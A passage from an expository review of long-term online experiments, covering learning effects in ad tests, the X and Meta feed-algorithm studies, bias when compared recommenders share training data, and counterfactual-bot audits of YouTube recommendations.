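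The fresh group works only if its members rarely see page B, because otherwise they learn too. On its own, the group measures only the immediate effect. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that, over longer periods, redrawing users daily gives more precise results than an ordinary test of the same size, and suggests doing so when the test doesn't need to detect learning. Comparing one-day users with long-exposed users also counts any fading of novelty as learning, because the one-day users have had little or no earlier contact with page B.

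Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra groups. It measures how much the difference between A and B has changed since the start of the test. In the example, that difference goes from 2 to −1.2, so the method estimates a learned loss of 3.2 clicks instead of 3.6. The estimate is too low because Christmas shopping increased the immediate effect from 2 to 2.4. They consider large errors of this kind rare in practice. That is plausible for sudden reactions such as the confusion over the email button, but Google was looking for changes so small that such an error could hide them.

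Sadeghi and colleagues' method needs fewer groups and was also more precise in their simulation of a 14-day test, in which the effect faded at a rate of 0.333 a day. Their method estimated the rate at 0.339, with a standard error of 0.05. A version of Google's approach, which splits people into 14 smaller groups that start at different times, estimated it at 0.581, with a standard error of 2.1. But the simulated effect did not vary with the season, and the extra groups are meant to deal with effects that do.

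### Learning curves and fewer ads

Hohnhold and colleagues used the cookie-cookie-day comparison to follow users through ten changes to the number of ads or how Google ranked them. After each change, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, and exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. On such a curve, the remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each month. If learning will eventually lower clicks by 25% and the gap halves each month, the drop is 12.5% after one month, 18.75% after two and about 22% after three. A company can therefore estimate the final effect before learning is complete, as long as the curve keeps its shape.

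The mere exposure rule from the section on simulations produces curves of this shape. Google's curves, which come from real users, therefore give the rule some support, at least for clicks on search ads. But they are averages over a population, so a smooth curve could also come from users who each changed abruptly at different times.

People became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, and Google built models to predict this change from measures of ad quality. It had few data points because each one required a study that usually lasted about three months. In 2011 the company changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. This is Google's own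 account, but it describes the company removing ads that it might have kept on the basis of a short test.

### Lost cookies and missing people

Cookies don't reliably identify people. Someone who clears them looks like a new user and may be assigned to a different group. Suppose that by December, 40% of the people in the search engine's page B group had recently arrived from page A in this way. The measured drop in clicks would be 15% instead of 25%. An analyst can limit the analysis to cookies that existed at the start, but people who never clear their cookies may differ from those who do.

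Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that such problems can affect the results of a long test more than the change being measured. One is survivorship bias, which arises when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users click on 12 ads per 100 searches and the other 200 click on 4. If page B drives the 200 away, the average rises from 10.4 to 12. Counting the people who left as zeros, and assuming everyone used to search equally often, gives 9.6 clicks per 100 original searches. This correctly shows a loss of clicks, but it does not separate the loss of users from changes in the habits of those who stayed.

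Hohnhold and colleagues argue that lost cookies are unlikely to explain their results, because they see no reason why ad quality should predict errors in cookies. They also checked, among other things, whether larger changes had larger effects. The argument is less convincing for survivorship bias, because poor ads could drive people away as well as make them click less.

LinkedIn avoided the cookie problem by tracking logged-in members. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, changed the minimum gap between ads on its mobile app. They assigned about a million members to each fixed gap. A comparison pool of about 50 million had a 0.42% chance of getting the test gap and otherwise got the normal one. After three months, members who saw more ads had become less likely to click on them, while those who saw fewer had become more likely to. These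 learned changes were much smaller than the immediate ones, but most had not levelled off. Less active members changed more slowly than daily users, so a short test would miss more of their adaptation.

### Tests that last for years

For 21 months, Pandora, an internet radio service, varied the number of audio ads its listeners heard. More ads led people to listen for fewer hours, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a reason to run long tests. The result may differ from LinkedIn's because the test was longer or because the ads were of a different type, since people can scroll past an ad in a feed but an audio ad interrupts the music.

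Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an even longer experiment, in which Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users since 2013. Such a group is called a holdout because the company withholds from it a change that other users receive. Facebook assigns people to the holdout when they open their accounts, and the group contained 0.5% of all users at the time of the study. Its members still see ads in a few places, such as some videos.

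In 2022 the researchers surveyed 39,717 Facebook users who saw ads and 13,449 who did not, in 13 countries. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen amount, between $5 and $100 in the United States. To encourage honest answers, they told participants that Facebook might select them and carry out their choice. The median valuation of a month's access was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads ran from −$3.06 to +$1.25, which rules out a typical loss of more than about 10% of Facebook's value to its users. The researchers also detected no difference between the two groups among people who had been on Facebook the longest.

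People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the valuations don't support the conclusion that ads made it noticeably worse for users. A company that used time as its measure of value would reach that conclusion.

The survey could have missed some of the harm because it covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month. If ads drove away the people who disliked them most, those people would be missing from the group with ads but not from the holdout. Facebook could check this by comparing how many of each group's original members still use the platform. When the paper appeared, four of the seven researchers were Meta employees, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

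A holdout measures the total effect of years with ads, including the immediate annoyance and any learned tolerance. These could cancel out if people with ads had learned to ignore them. To measure the tolerance separately, Facebook would need a post-period in which some people from both groups saw the same number of ads. The holdout also can't show what Facebook would be like without advertising, because people in the holdout use a service that other people's ads pay for.

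### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Outside researchers can run a live experiment without a company's help if its product lets users choose between two versions. In 2023, X had a "For you" tab with posts chosen by an algorithm and a "Following" tab with posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the study, 1,206 of them had been using the "Following" tab and 3,759 the "For you" tab.

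This let the researchers test both directions. They compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

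| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
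| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2). They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably (1.8 to 13.0).

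These intervals are wide, and several have lower ends close to zero. The combined measure of views on policy and news is stronger evidence because it does not depend on picking out the questions that happened to show an effect. The results for switching off are more precise because that group was three times as large. The reported P value for the combined measure implies an interval of about −0.03 to +0.06, so a full reversal of the 0.12 shift is very unlikely.

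The researchers could not force anyone to stay on the assigned tab. In the survey, 85% said they had stayed on it always or most of the time. Among those who ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, the figure was 89%. The main analysis compares people by the tab they were assigned, whether or not they used it. This preserves the random comparison but slightly dilutes the effect. An estimate for people who followed their assignment gave very similar results. About 22% of those who completed the first survey did not complete the last. People who had to switch tabs were slightly more likely to drop out, but the researchers' checks suggest that this does not explain the findings.

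The extension also recorded what people saw. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Among political posts, the share of conservative ones was 2.5 percentage points higher. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the effect to the algorithm promoting highly engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in this setting. The same kind of ranking could push people in a different direction on another platform or in another country.

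### Why removing an algorithm need not undo its effects

Switching the algorithm on changed whom people followed. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was 3.7 percentage points (0.5 to 7.0). People who switched the algorithm off didn't follow noticeably different accounts from those who left it on.

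This matters because the chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that post equally often, and ten belong to political activists, so activists write 10% of her chronological feed. She switches to the algorithm, which raises their share to 20%, and she follows 15 more activists. When she switches back, 25 of her 115 accounts belong to activists, who now write about 22% of her chronological feed. A test that only removed the algorithm would show almost no change in her exposure, and researchers might conclude that the algorithm had little influence on what she reads.

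Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological tab throughout. This works like a post-period for exposure because both groups' feeds were chronological. The data come from the minority of participants who ran the extension, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

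The study didn't measure opinions after people had switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The evidence that opinions persist comes from people who were already using the algorithm before the study and whose views didn't change when they stopped. Their views may have persisted because they kept following the same accounts, because opinions are slow to change back, or because the algorithm had never affected them much.

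The last possibility is hard to rule out because users had chosen their own starting feeds. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so everyone on the chronological feed had opted out of it. These users were slightly older on average, more of them had been to college, and they used X more often and more for news. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained when the researchers weighted the two groups to match on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. Although each effect comes from a random comparison, the difference between the two effects could therefore reflect differences between the groups of users.

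A crossover experiment could settle whether the algorithm's effect on people's views lasts after it is switched off. Researchers would randomly assign people who had never used the algorithm to one of four groups: always off, always on, off then on, and on then off. The effect would have lasted if the views of the on-then-off group stayed close to those of the always-on group instead of returning to those of the always-off group. A company could run this test on new users, whom it can assign before they have chosen a feed or followed anyone. The test would also show what happens over periods longer than seven weeks.

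### The 2020 Meta election study

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence on this question came from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023, and Gauthier and colleagues summarise them. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

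The Meta study tested only the removal of the algorithm, so it doesn't show that the algorithm had no influence on politics. On X, removal had no detectable effect on opinions either. Both results could occur if the algorithms had already affected people before the studies began. But Meta's algorithm may never have had such an effect, since the platforms, years and content were all different. The X experiment makes the Meta result less reassuring, but it doesn't show that adding Meta's algorithm would have changed anyone's views.

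Studies in which people leave a platform altogether fit the idea that effects persist through the accounts people follow, because leaving also cuts them off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform also frees up time and removes contact with friends, so these studies can't isolate the role of the accounts. Another experiment used a browser tool to re-rank posts within X's algorithmic feed, which changed people's hostility towards the other party (a later section covers such tools).

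A later dispute over the Meta study concerns the algorithm it used for comparison. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, "Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?", Bagchi and colleagues discussed temporary changes that Meta made to its algorithm while the study was running. Suppose a platform's usual algorithm shows people 12 posts a day from unreliable sources and a chronological feed shows them 8. If the company temporarily changes the algorithm so that it also shows 8, an experiment run during that period will find no difference in exposure, although switching from the usual algorithm to the chronological feed would have cut exposure by a third.

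The random assignment remains valid despite temporary changes, so the comparison still estimates the effect of replacing the algorithm that was running at the time. But the result may not apply to the algorithm that people use in an ordinary month. To judge whether it does, researchers need a dated record of every change to the ranking, and preferably a repeat of the experiment after the temporary changes have ended. Gauthier and colleagues faced the same difficulty with X, which could have altered its algorithm during the study without their knowledge.

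## Tests in which the compared algorithms share training data

Most of the tests in the previous section assume that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version another user gets. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. It is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, which also requires each version to be a single thing, so that the people testing version B get the same B that everyone would get after a launch.

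A recommender that retrains during a test can violate both requirements. Suppose a video app tests a new algorithm that shows more videos uploaded the same day. The app logs which of these videos people in the test group finish and which they skip, and it retrains both algorithms on the shared log. The old algorithm then learns which new videos are good without showing its own users the bad ones. Its users get better recommendations than they would have without the test, which makes the new algorithm's advantage look smaller than it is.

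In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises in a test of two algorithms because each learns from data the other produced. The pooled log in Merkov and colleagues' simulation caused harm because one model ignored a fact that had shaped the data, but symbiosis bias can occur even if neither model ignores such a fact.

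The company wants to know how well the winning algorithm will perform after launch, when it will train on reactions to its own recommendations. Only one algorithm will be running by then, so the feedback loop between the two will be gone. A good test therefore lets each algorithm learn from reactions to its own recommendations but not from reactions to the other's. Freezing both models during the test removes the loop between them, but also the loops that the company wants to measure.

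### A model of the bias

Brennan and colleagues write the outcome for user i as

Y(i) = β(z_i) + δ(z_i)M + Σ_j w_ij γ(z_i, z_j).

- z_i is the algorithm that user i gets, either 1 (the new one) or 0 (the old one).
- β is the algorithm's direct effect on its user.
- M is the number of items in the catalogue, and δ is how much each item adds to the outcome.
- w_ij is how much user j's behaviour informs the recommendations that user i gets. It is large for people with similar tastes.
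- γ(z_i, z_j) is how much user i's algorithm gains from data that user j's algorithm produced.

Suppose the outcome is the share of recommended videos that a user finishes, each user's weights w_ij add up to 1, and β and δ are the same for both algorithms. Data from algorithm 1 add 0.04 to everyone's outcome, whichever algorithm they have, and data from algorithm 0 add 0.01. If the company gave everyone algorithm 1, the outcome would be 0.03 higher than if it gave everyone algorithm 0.

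When a test splits users evenly between two algorithms that share training data, both algorithms learn from the same mixture of data from the two groups. Users in both groups gain 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.025, so the measured difference is zero. The test therefore fails to detect algorithm 1's only advantage, which is that it produces more useful data.

If algorithm 1 also had a direct effect 0.01 lower than algorithm 0's, launching it would still gain 0.02. But the test would show a loss of 0.01, so the company would reject the better algorithm.

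### Separate data and separate catalogues

The most obvious remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own users' data. In the original example, algorithm 1 then gains 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and algorithm 0 gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The measured difference is 0.015, half the true one, because each algorithm learns from half as much data as it would after launch.

Unequal group sizes make this worse. Companies often try a new algorithm on a small share of users first. With 5% of users, algorithm 1 gains 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 from its own data, while algorithm 0 gains 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so algorithm 1 now appears to be 0.0075 worse. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games company Roblox, warn in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that small treatment groups and data shaped by the existing system can each make a test result differ substantially from the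 effect of a full launch.

A company can avoid the imbalance by comparing two groups of 5%, each with its own data, and leaving the other 90% on the old algorithm and out of the comparison. The measured difference is then 0.0015, which has the right sign but is only a twentieth of the true effect. Multiplying it by 20 would recover the true effect in this model, but in practice an algorithm may improve more from its first million records than from the next million.

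Another design randomly splits both the users and the items in half, and each group of users sees only its own half of the catalogue. This keeps the amount of data per item realistic. Suppose a million users each watch ten videos from a catalogue of 100,000, or 100 views per video on average. Splitting only the users would leave each algorithm with 50 views per video, but splitting the videos too brings this back to 100, because each group then has 500,000 users and 50,000 videos.

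The drawback is a smaller choice of videos, which may hurt one algorithm more than the other. In Brennan and colleagues' formula, this adds an error of M(δ_0 − δ_1)/2. If the full catalogue is worth 0.05 to users of algorithm 1 and 0.03 to users of algorithm 0, halving it takes 0.01 off algorithm 1's measured advantage. Companies that use this design have to assume that a system's performance with part of its catalogue predicts its performance with the full catalogue.

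### Clusters of similar users

A third design lets the algorithms share data but tries to keep the sharing from distorting the comparison. The company groups users with similar tastes into clusters and randomly assigns whole clusters to one algorithm or the other. The system chooses each user's recommendations mostly from the behaviour of similar users, so most of the useful data for each user come from people with the same algorithm.

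The remaining error depends on how much learning crosses between clusters. If a fifth of it does, the test measures about 0.024 instead of the full 0.03. In this example, clustering has less error than separate training as long as less than half of the learning crosses between clusters.

The table shows the differences that the designs would measure when the direct effects are equal and when algorithm 1's is 0.02 lower.

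| Comparison | Equal direct effects | Algorithm 1's direct effect 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment (the true effect) | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Shared data | 0 | −0.020 |
| Separate data, equal halves | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Clusters, a fifth of learning crosses | 0.024 | 0.004 |

In the second case, separate training also picks the wrong algorithm, although neither algorithm has seen the other's data.

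Clustering makes the results less precise because precision depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of users. If everyone in a cluster behaved identically, 10,000 users in 100 clusters would provide only as much information as 100 users. The clusters also have to reflect how the system learns, which outsiders can't see and a company can only approximate from past behaviour.

A company could instead run a switchback experiment, in which it switches all its users back and forth between the two algorithms. But data from one period remain in the log during the next, and effects on users also carry over. For example, someone may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the other. Many companies also don't want to risk giving a new algorithm to everyone, even briefly.

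### Weighting the shared data

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes keeping all the data but weighting each record differently for each algorithm. Suppose algorithm 1 shows a long video to 600 of its 1,000 users and a short one to the other 400, while algorithm 0 shows a long video to 400 of its 1,000 users and a short one to the other 600. The pooled data is half long videos and half short ones, which matches neither algorithm.

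Of the 1,000 records of long videos, 60% come from algorithm 1, compared with 50% of all records. When training algorithm 1, the company therefore gives each long-video record a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each short-video record a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted log contains the equivalent of 1,200 long videos and 800 short ones, the same 60:40 mixture that algorithm 1 produces by itself. For algorithm 0, the company swaps the two weights.

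Separate training also produces the right mixture, but it requires discarding half the records. The 2,000 weighted records are equivalent to about 1,920 unweighted ones by a standard measure of effective sample size. Si proves that these weights vary less than any others that reproduce the right mixture. In practice, a recommendation has many features besides length, so the company has to train a model to predict which group each record came from, in addition to the two separate recommenders.

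Si tested the method in a simulated app that ranks videos by both how likely people are to finish them and how long they are expected to watch. The two algorithms gave slightly different weight to finishing. Si ran the test 100 times, with 1.28 million simulated users each time. The table shows the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the 100 runs in brackets. The last column comes from A/A tests, in which the two algorithms were identical, so a correct significance test would give a false positive about 5% of the time.

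| Training during the test | Error, half of users get the new algorithm | Error, a fifth get it | False alarms in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1.8 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.2) | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 (0.1) | 1.3 (0.1) | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.0) | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.4) | 45% |

Sharing training data gave precise but wrong estimates. With groups of equal size, separate data gave estimates that were nearly right on average but could be far off in any one test. With only a fifth of users on the new algorithm, separate data had the largest average error of the four methods. Weighting had the smallest average error in both cases.

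The false alarms are a serious problem for both separate and weighted training. An ordinary significance test treats users as independent, but everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model. Two identical algorithms trained on different data come to differ by chance, and each group's behaviour changes with its model. With separate data, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, but the results of repeated tests varied by 1.5 points. The false alarms were less frequent for the other two outcomes, at about 10% with weighting and 60% to 65% with separate data. A company that separates its training data therefore needs repeated A/A tests to measure how much its results vary by chance.

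### Filtering the shared data

A simpler alternative to weighting is to discard only the records that one algorithm would have been unlikely to produce. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tried this at the advertising company Dable, whose models choose an ad and bid for the space to show it. A record exists only if the bid wins, so two models can produce different data by choosing different ads or by bidding different amounts. The filter replays each of the old model's records through the new model. It keeps the record if the new model would have ranked the same ad highly enough and its bid would not have been too far below the old model's.

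In their simulation, the researchers measured how much each model's choices differed from those of a model that had served every user and trained only on its own data. On a scale where 0 means identical choices, the difference was 6.61 with shared data, 0.80 with separate data and 0.51 with a filter that kept only records where both models chose the same ad. The filter kept 22% of the old model's records, but it produced a smaller difference than separate training in all ten runs.

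A live test compared two filters against shared and separate data for one advertiser over three days. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency. A filter based only on bids came closest to that, at 20.02, while shared data gave 9.73 and separate data 10.74. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.33 to 32.16 for the reference and 5.95 to 20.08 for shared data), so chance could explain the ranking. The simulation does not support the bid filter either, because filtering on bids made almost no difference there. The live test did not include the filter that performed best in the simulation.

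### Simulating the test designs

Brennan and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation adapted from Chaney and colleagues' community of viewers, again with 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods. This time users could also take no item, and the researchers measured how often they took one. Everyone got random recommendations for the first ten periods. The researchers then compared four algorithms in pairs. One recommended items at random, one recommended what each user would actually like best, one recommended items similar to those the user had already chosen, and one recommended what similar users had chosen.

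With shared data, the measured take-up for an algorithm was sometimes almost ten times its true value. The error usually shrank as more users got that algorithm, as one would expect if it had been learning from its competitor's exploration. The bias was often larger for one algorithm than for the other, since algorithms differ in how much they gain from a competitor's data, and the random algorithm gains nothing.

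When users' tastes fell into distinct groups, all three alternative designs reduced the error in the estimated difference between algorithms. Separating both users and items generally worked best and clustering worst. The first result is surprising because the formula for that design includes all the error of separate training plus another term. One possible reason is that the formula leaves out the benefit of keeping the number of views per item realistic.

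The ranking was not stable, though. In one comparison, separating users and items gave the most biased estimate of an algorithm's take-up when tastes were strongly grouped, while shared data and clustering did worst when they weren't. Clustering did not create a new error in the opposite direction, as the other two designs sometimes did by leaving the algorithms too little data or too few items. The simulation had only 100 users, so splitting the data left each algorithm with very little to learn from. This problem may be smaller on a platform with millions of users.

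### A test across countries

Brennan and colleagues also looked for symbiosis bias in a real test on a global recommender with millions of users. The company had assigned whole countries to either the existing algorithm or one that boosted recently published content. Countries are natural clusters because people tend to watch the same things as others in their country, though there is some overlap in what people watch across countries.

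The researchers measured each country's exposure to the treated countries by how much its users and theirs had engaged with the same content before the test. If the algorithms were sharing useful data, people in control countries with high exposure should have started to see and watch more recent content, even though their own algorithm had not changed. Consumption of recent content did rise more in control countries with more exposure. Among treated countries, exposure made almost no difference.

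Such leakage would make the boost appear to increase consumption of recent content less than it did. It would also explain the difference between treated and control countries, since the treated countries already had their own exploration of recent content.

The analysis compares consumption before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous evidence of how cluster quality affects the bias. The company randomly chose which countries got the boost, but a country's overlap with those countries also depends on its language and tastes. A new series popular in several similar countries could raise the consumption of recent content in all of them, even if their algorithms shared no training data. The near-zero relationship among treated countries makes this explanation less likely, because such a series should have affected them too. A stronger test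 would randomly vary whether the algorithms shared data and compare the control countries' consumption with and without sharing.

### When a biased test still picks the right algorithm

A company choosing between two algorithms may only need to know which one is better, not by how much. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) worked out when a test can identify the better one despite shared data. They studied several bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and observing the rewards, and measured performance by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

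Suppose a website recommends one of two cleaning companies to each customer. The first satisfies 80% of customers and the second 20%, but the website doesn't know this. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends the one that has satisfied a larger share of its customers so far. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the first company disappoints its first customer and the second satisfies its first. The first company's share is then 0, and the second's can never fall back to 0, so the algorithm recommends the worse company forever. Each of those recommendations satisfies 0.6 fewer customers on average than recommending the better company would. Averaged over all possible starts, the greedy algorithm therefore satisfies at least 24 fewer customers per 1,000 than always recommending the better company, however long it runs.

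A more careful algorithm occasionally tries a random company, less often as it learns. By itself, it loses much less than the greedy algorithm in the long run. But if the two share data in a test, the careful algorithm's trials soon reveal that the first company is better, and the greedy algorithm then recommends that company without any further trials. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret stops growing with the number of customers, while the careful algorithm's continues to grow. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, although it would do worse after a launch.

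Sharing data does not reverse the result when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. An algorithm that recommends random companies too often will keep doing so even if another algorithm's data have shown which company is best. Li and colleagues prove for two standard families of bandit algorithms that the algorithm with less excess exploration has lower regret, whether it runs alone or shares data. In simulations with one of these families, sharing data also made a single test more likely to pick the better algorithm, perhaps because both algorithms faced the same lucky or unlucky ratings.

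A company usually doesn't know in advance whether its new algorithm explores too much or too little. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average outcome across all users as the company gradually moves more of them to the apparent winner. If the average gets worse, the apparent winner may have been benefiting from the other algorithm's exploration. But in their simulation of a greedy algorithm and a careful one, total regret rose sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96% of users, so a company that stopped at half would have had no warning. The stages of a launch also happen at different times, so a change in season could cause a false alarm or hide a real problem.

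These results assume that all users have the same preferences and that those preferences don't change with use. Personalisation could reduce the bias, since a model trained only on one person's data would learn nothing from the other group. User adaptation could change the rewards themselves. Li and colleagues also conjecture that no test design can identify the better algorithm in every case. (A later section covers keeping part of the exposure permanently random.)

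### Chatbots trained on pooled conversations

The same bias could affect a test of two chatbots if the developer retrained both on conversations from all users while the test was running. The evidence above comes from recommenders, advertising and simple bandits, so it doesn't show how often the bias occurs in chatbot tests or how large it would be. Li and colleagues mention conversational language models only as a case future work could extend their results to.

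A developer may train a model on users' reactions before an A/B test, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If the developer keeps both versions' parameters fixed while the test runs, neither version can learn from the other's users during that time. But if the developer then trains the next model on everyone's reactions, that model learns from reactions to both versions, including the one that lost. The test therefore can't show how the winner would have developed if it had trained only on its own conversations.

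## Audits of recommenders from outside the company

Researchers outside a platform usually can't read its logs or decide which algorithm each user gets. The X experiment described earlier avoided this problem because X let people switch between two feeds. On platforms without such a switch, outsiders can still record what people watch, run their own accounts, or rearrange a page after it reaches someone's browser.

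### Panels and test accounts

In a panel study, volunteers let researchers record the web pages they visit. These studies found that people's viewing of radical YouTube videos did not, on average, increase over many months or during long sessions, and that it closely matched what the same people looked at elsewhere on the web.

In an audit with test accounts, a program watches videos by a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the first recommendation, and records everything the site recommends. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes one audit that used 360 such accounts to represent six types of viewer from across the American political spectrum. Some audits have found that blindly following recommendations leads to politically slanted videos. These results suggest that YouTube is at least partly responsible, whereas the panel results suggest that viewers are.

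Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, explain why neither panels of viewers nor test accounts can show whether YouTube's recommendations make people's viewing more partisan. Suppose 20% of the videos a man in a panel watches are highly partisan. The panel doesn't record what YouTube recommended to him, so the recommendations may have raised his share from 10% or lowered it from 30%. If 15% of the videos are partisan when a test account clicks only on recommendations, we still don't know the effect of the recommendations, because a similar viewer who ignored them might have watched a larger or smaller share of partisan videos.

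An audit's result also depends on the kind of viewer the account imitates. Heavy viewers of extreme videos are too rare to appear in most surveys, and an invented watch history can easily contain far more extreme material than any real person watches.

### Four copies of one viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods. They started with the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans, which the market research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. From this they selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each and called the viewers focal users. Of these histories, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right content. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full sample, so the researchers deliberately included many more than random selection would have. The 93 came from a pool of 144 histories belonging to 90 people, so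 at least one person must appear more than once.

For each history, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four programs logged in to four Google accounts with cleared histories and watched the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube then had the same viewing record for all four.
2. One account, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
3. The other three stopped following the person and took 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always chose the first video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
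4. The researchers gave each video a score for the political leaning of its channel and compared the four paths.

YouTube's recommendations are partly random, so the researchers repeated the procedure an average of 2.61 times per focal user. To fit several months of viewing into two or three days, the accounts watched each video for half as long as the focal user had, up to ten minutes.

On the political scale, 0 is the average, positive scores are right-leaning, and the standard deviation is 0.08. A score above 0.16 counts as far right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as the control's score minus the score of an account that followed recommendations. If the control's videos average 0.15 and the other account's average 0.10, the preference is 0.05.

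| How the account chose videos | Estimated preference (confidence interval) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First in the sidebar | 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) | 0.36 |
| Random from the sidebar | 0.016 (0.013 to 0.019) | 0.20 |
| Random from the homepage | 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) | 0.59 |

All three estimates are positive, so YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan videos than the real users had watched. Each estimate is the constant in a regression that also includes the numbers of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60, so it is not a simple average. Every additional far-right video widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would add 0.04 to 0.06. The gap was small for centrist users, and most of the moderating effect therefore comes from people who had watched a lot of far-right content.

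The gap did not grow or shrink over the 60 recommended videos. It would have changed if the recommendations had become steadily more extreme. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The method also helped to explain an earlier finding from panel data, that people who watch several highly partisan videos in a row go on to watch more of them. When the accounts followed recommendations after such a burst, they generally got less partisan videos than the real person had chosen, which suggests that the recommender was not overreacting to the burst.

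A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist person's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist viewer's. The homepage's average score also became neutral after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 did not change how fast the sidebar adjusted, but it made the homepage adjust more slowly.

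### What the difference measures

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that "a user's preferences are the primary determinant of their experience" on YouTube, at least since 2019. In their introduction, they describe a feedback loop in which preferences and the platform shape each other. But when they interpret their results, they call preferences "exogenous" (coming from outside the system), which their experiment doesn't establish.

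The man in the earlier example watches 20% partisan videos, while an account that follows his recommendations gets 15%. The method attributes the difference of 5 percentage points to his preference, which implies that the recommender moderates his viewing. But he chose his videos while seeing YouTube's recommendations. Without them, he might have come across few partisan videos and had a partisan share of 10%. He reaches 20% because the sidebar offers him more partisan videos than he would have found, and he clicks on them more readily than on the rest. In that case, the recommendations doubled his partisan viewing, although the experiment shows moderation.

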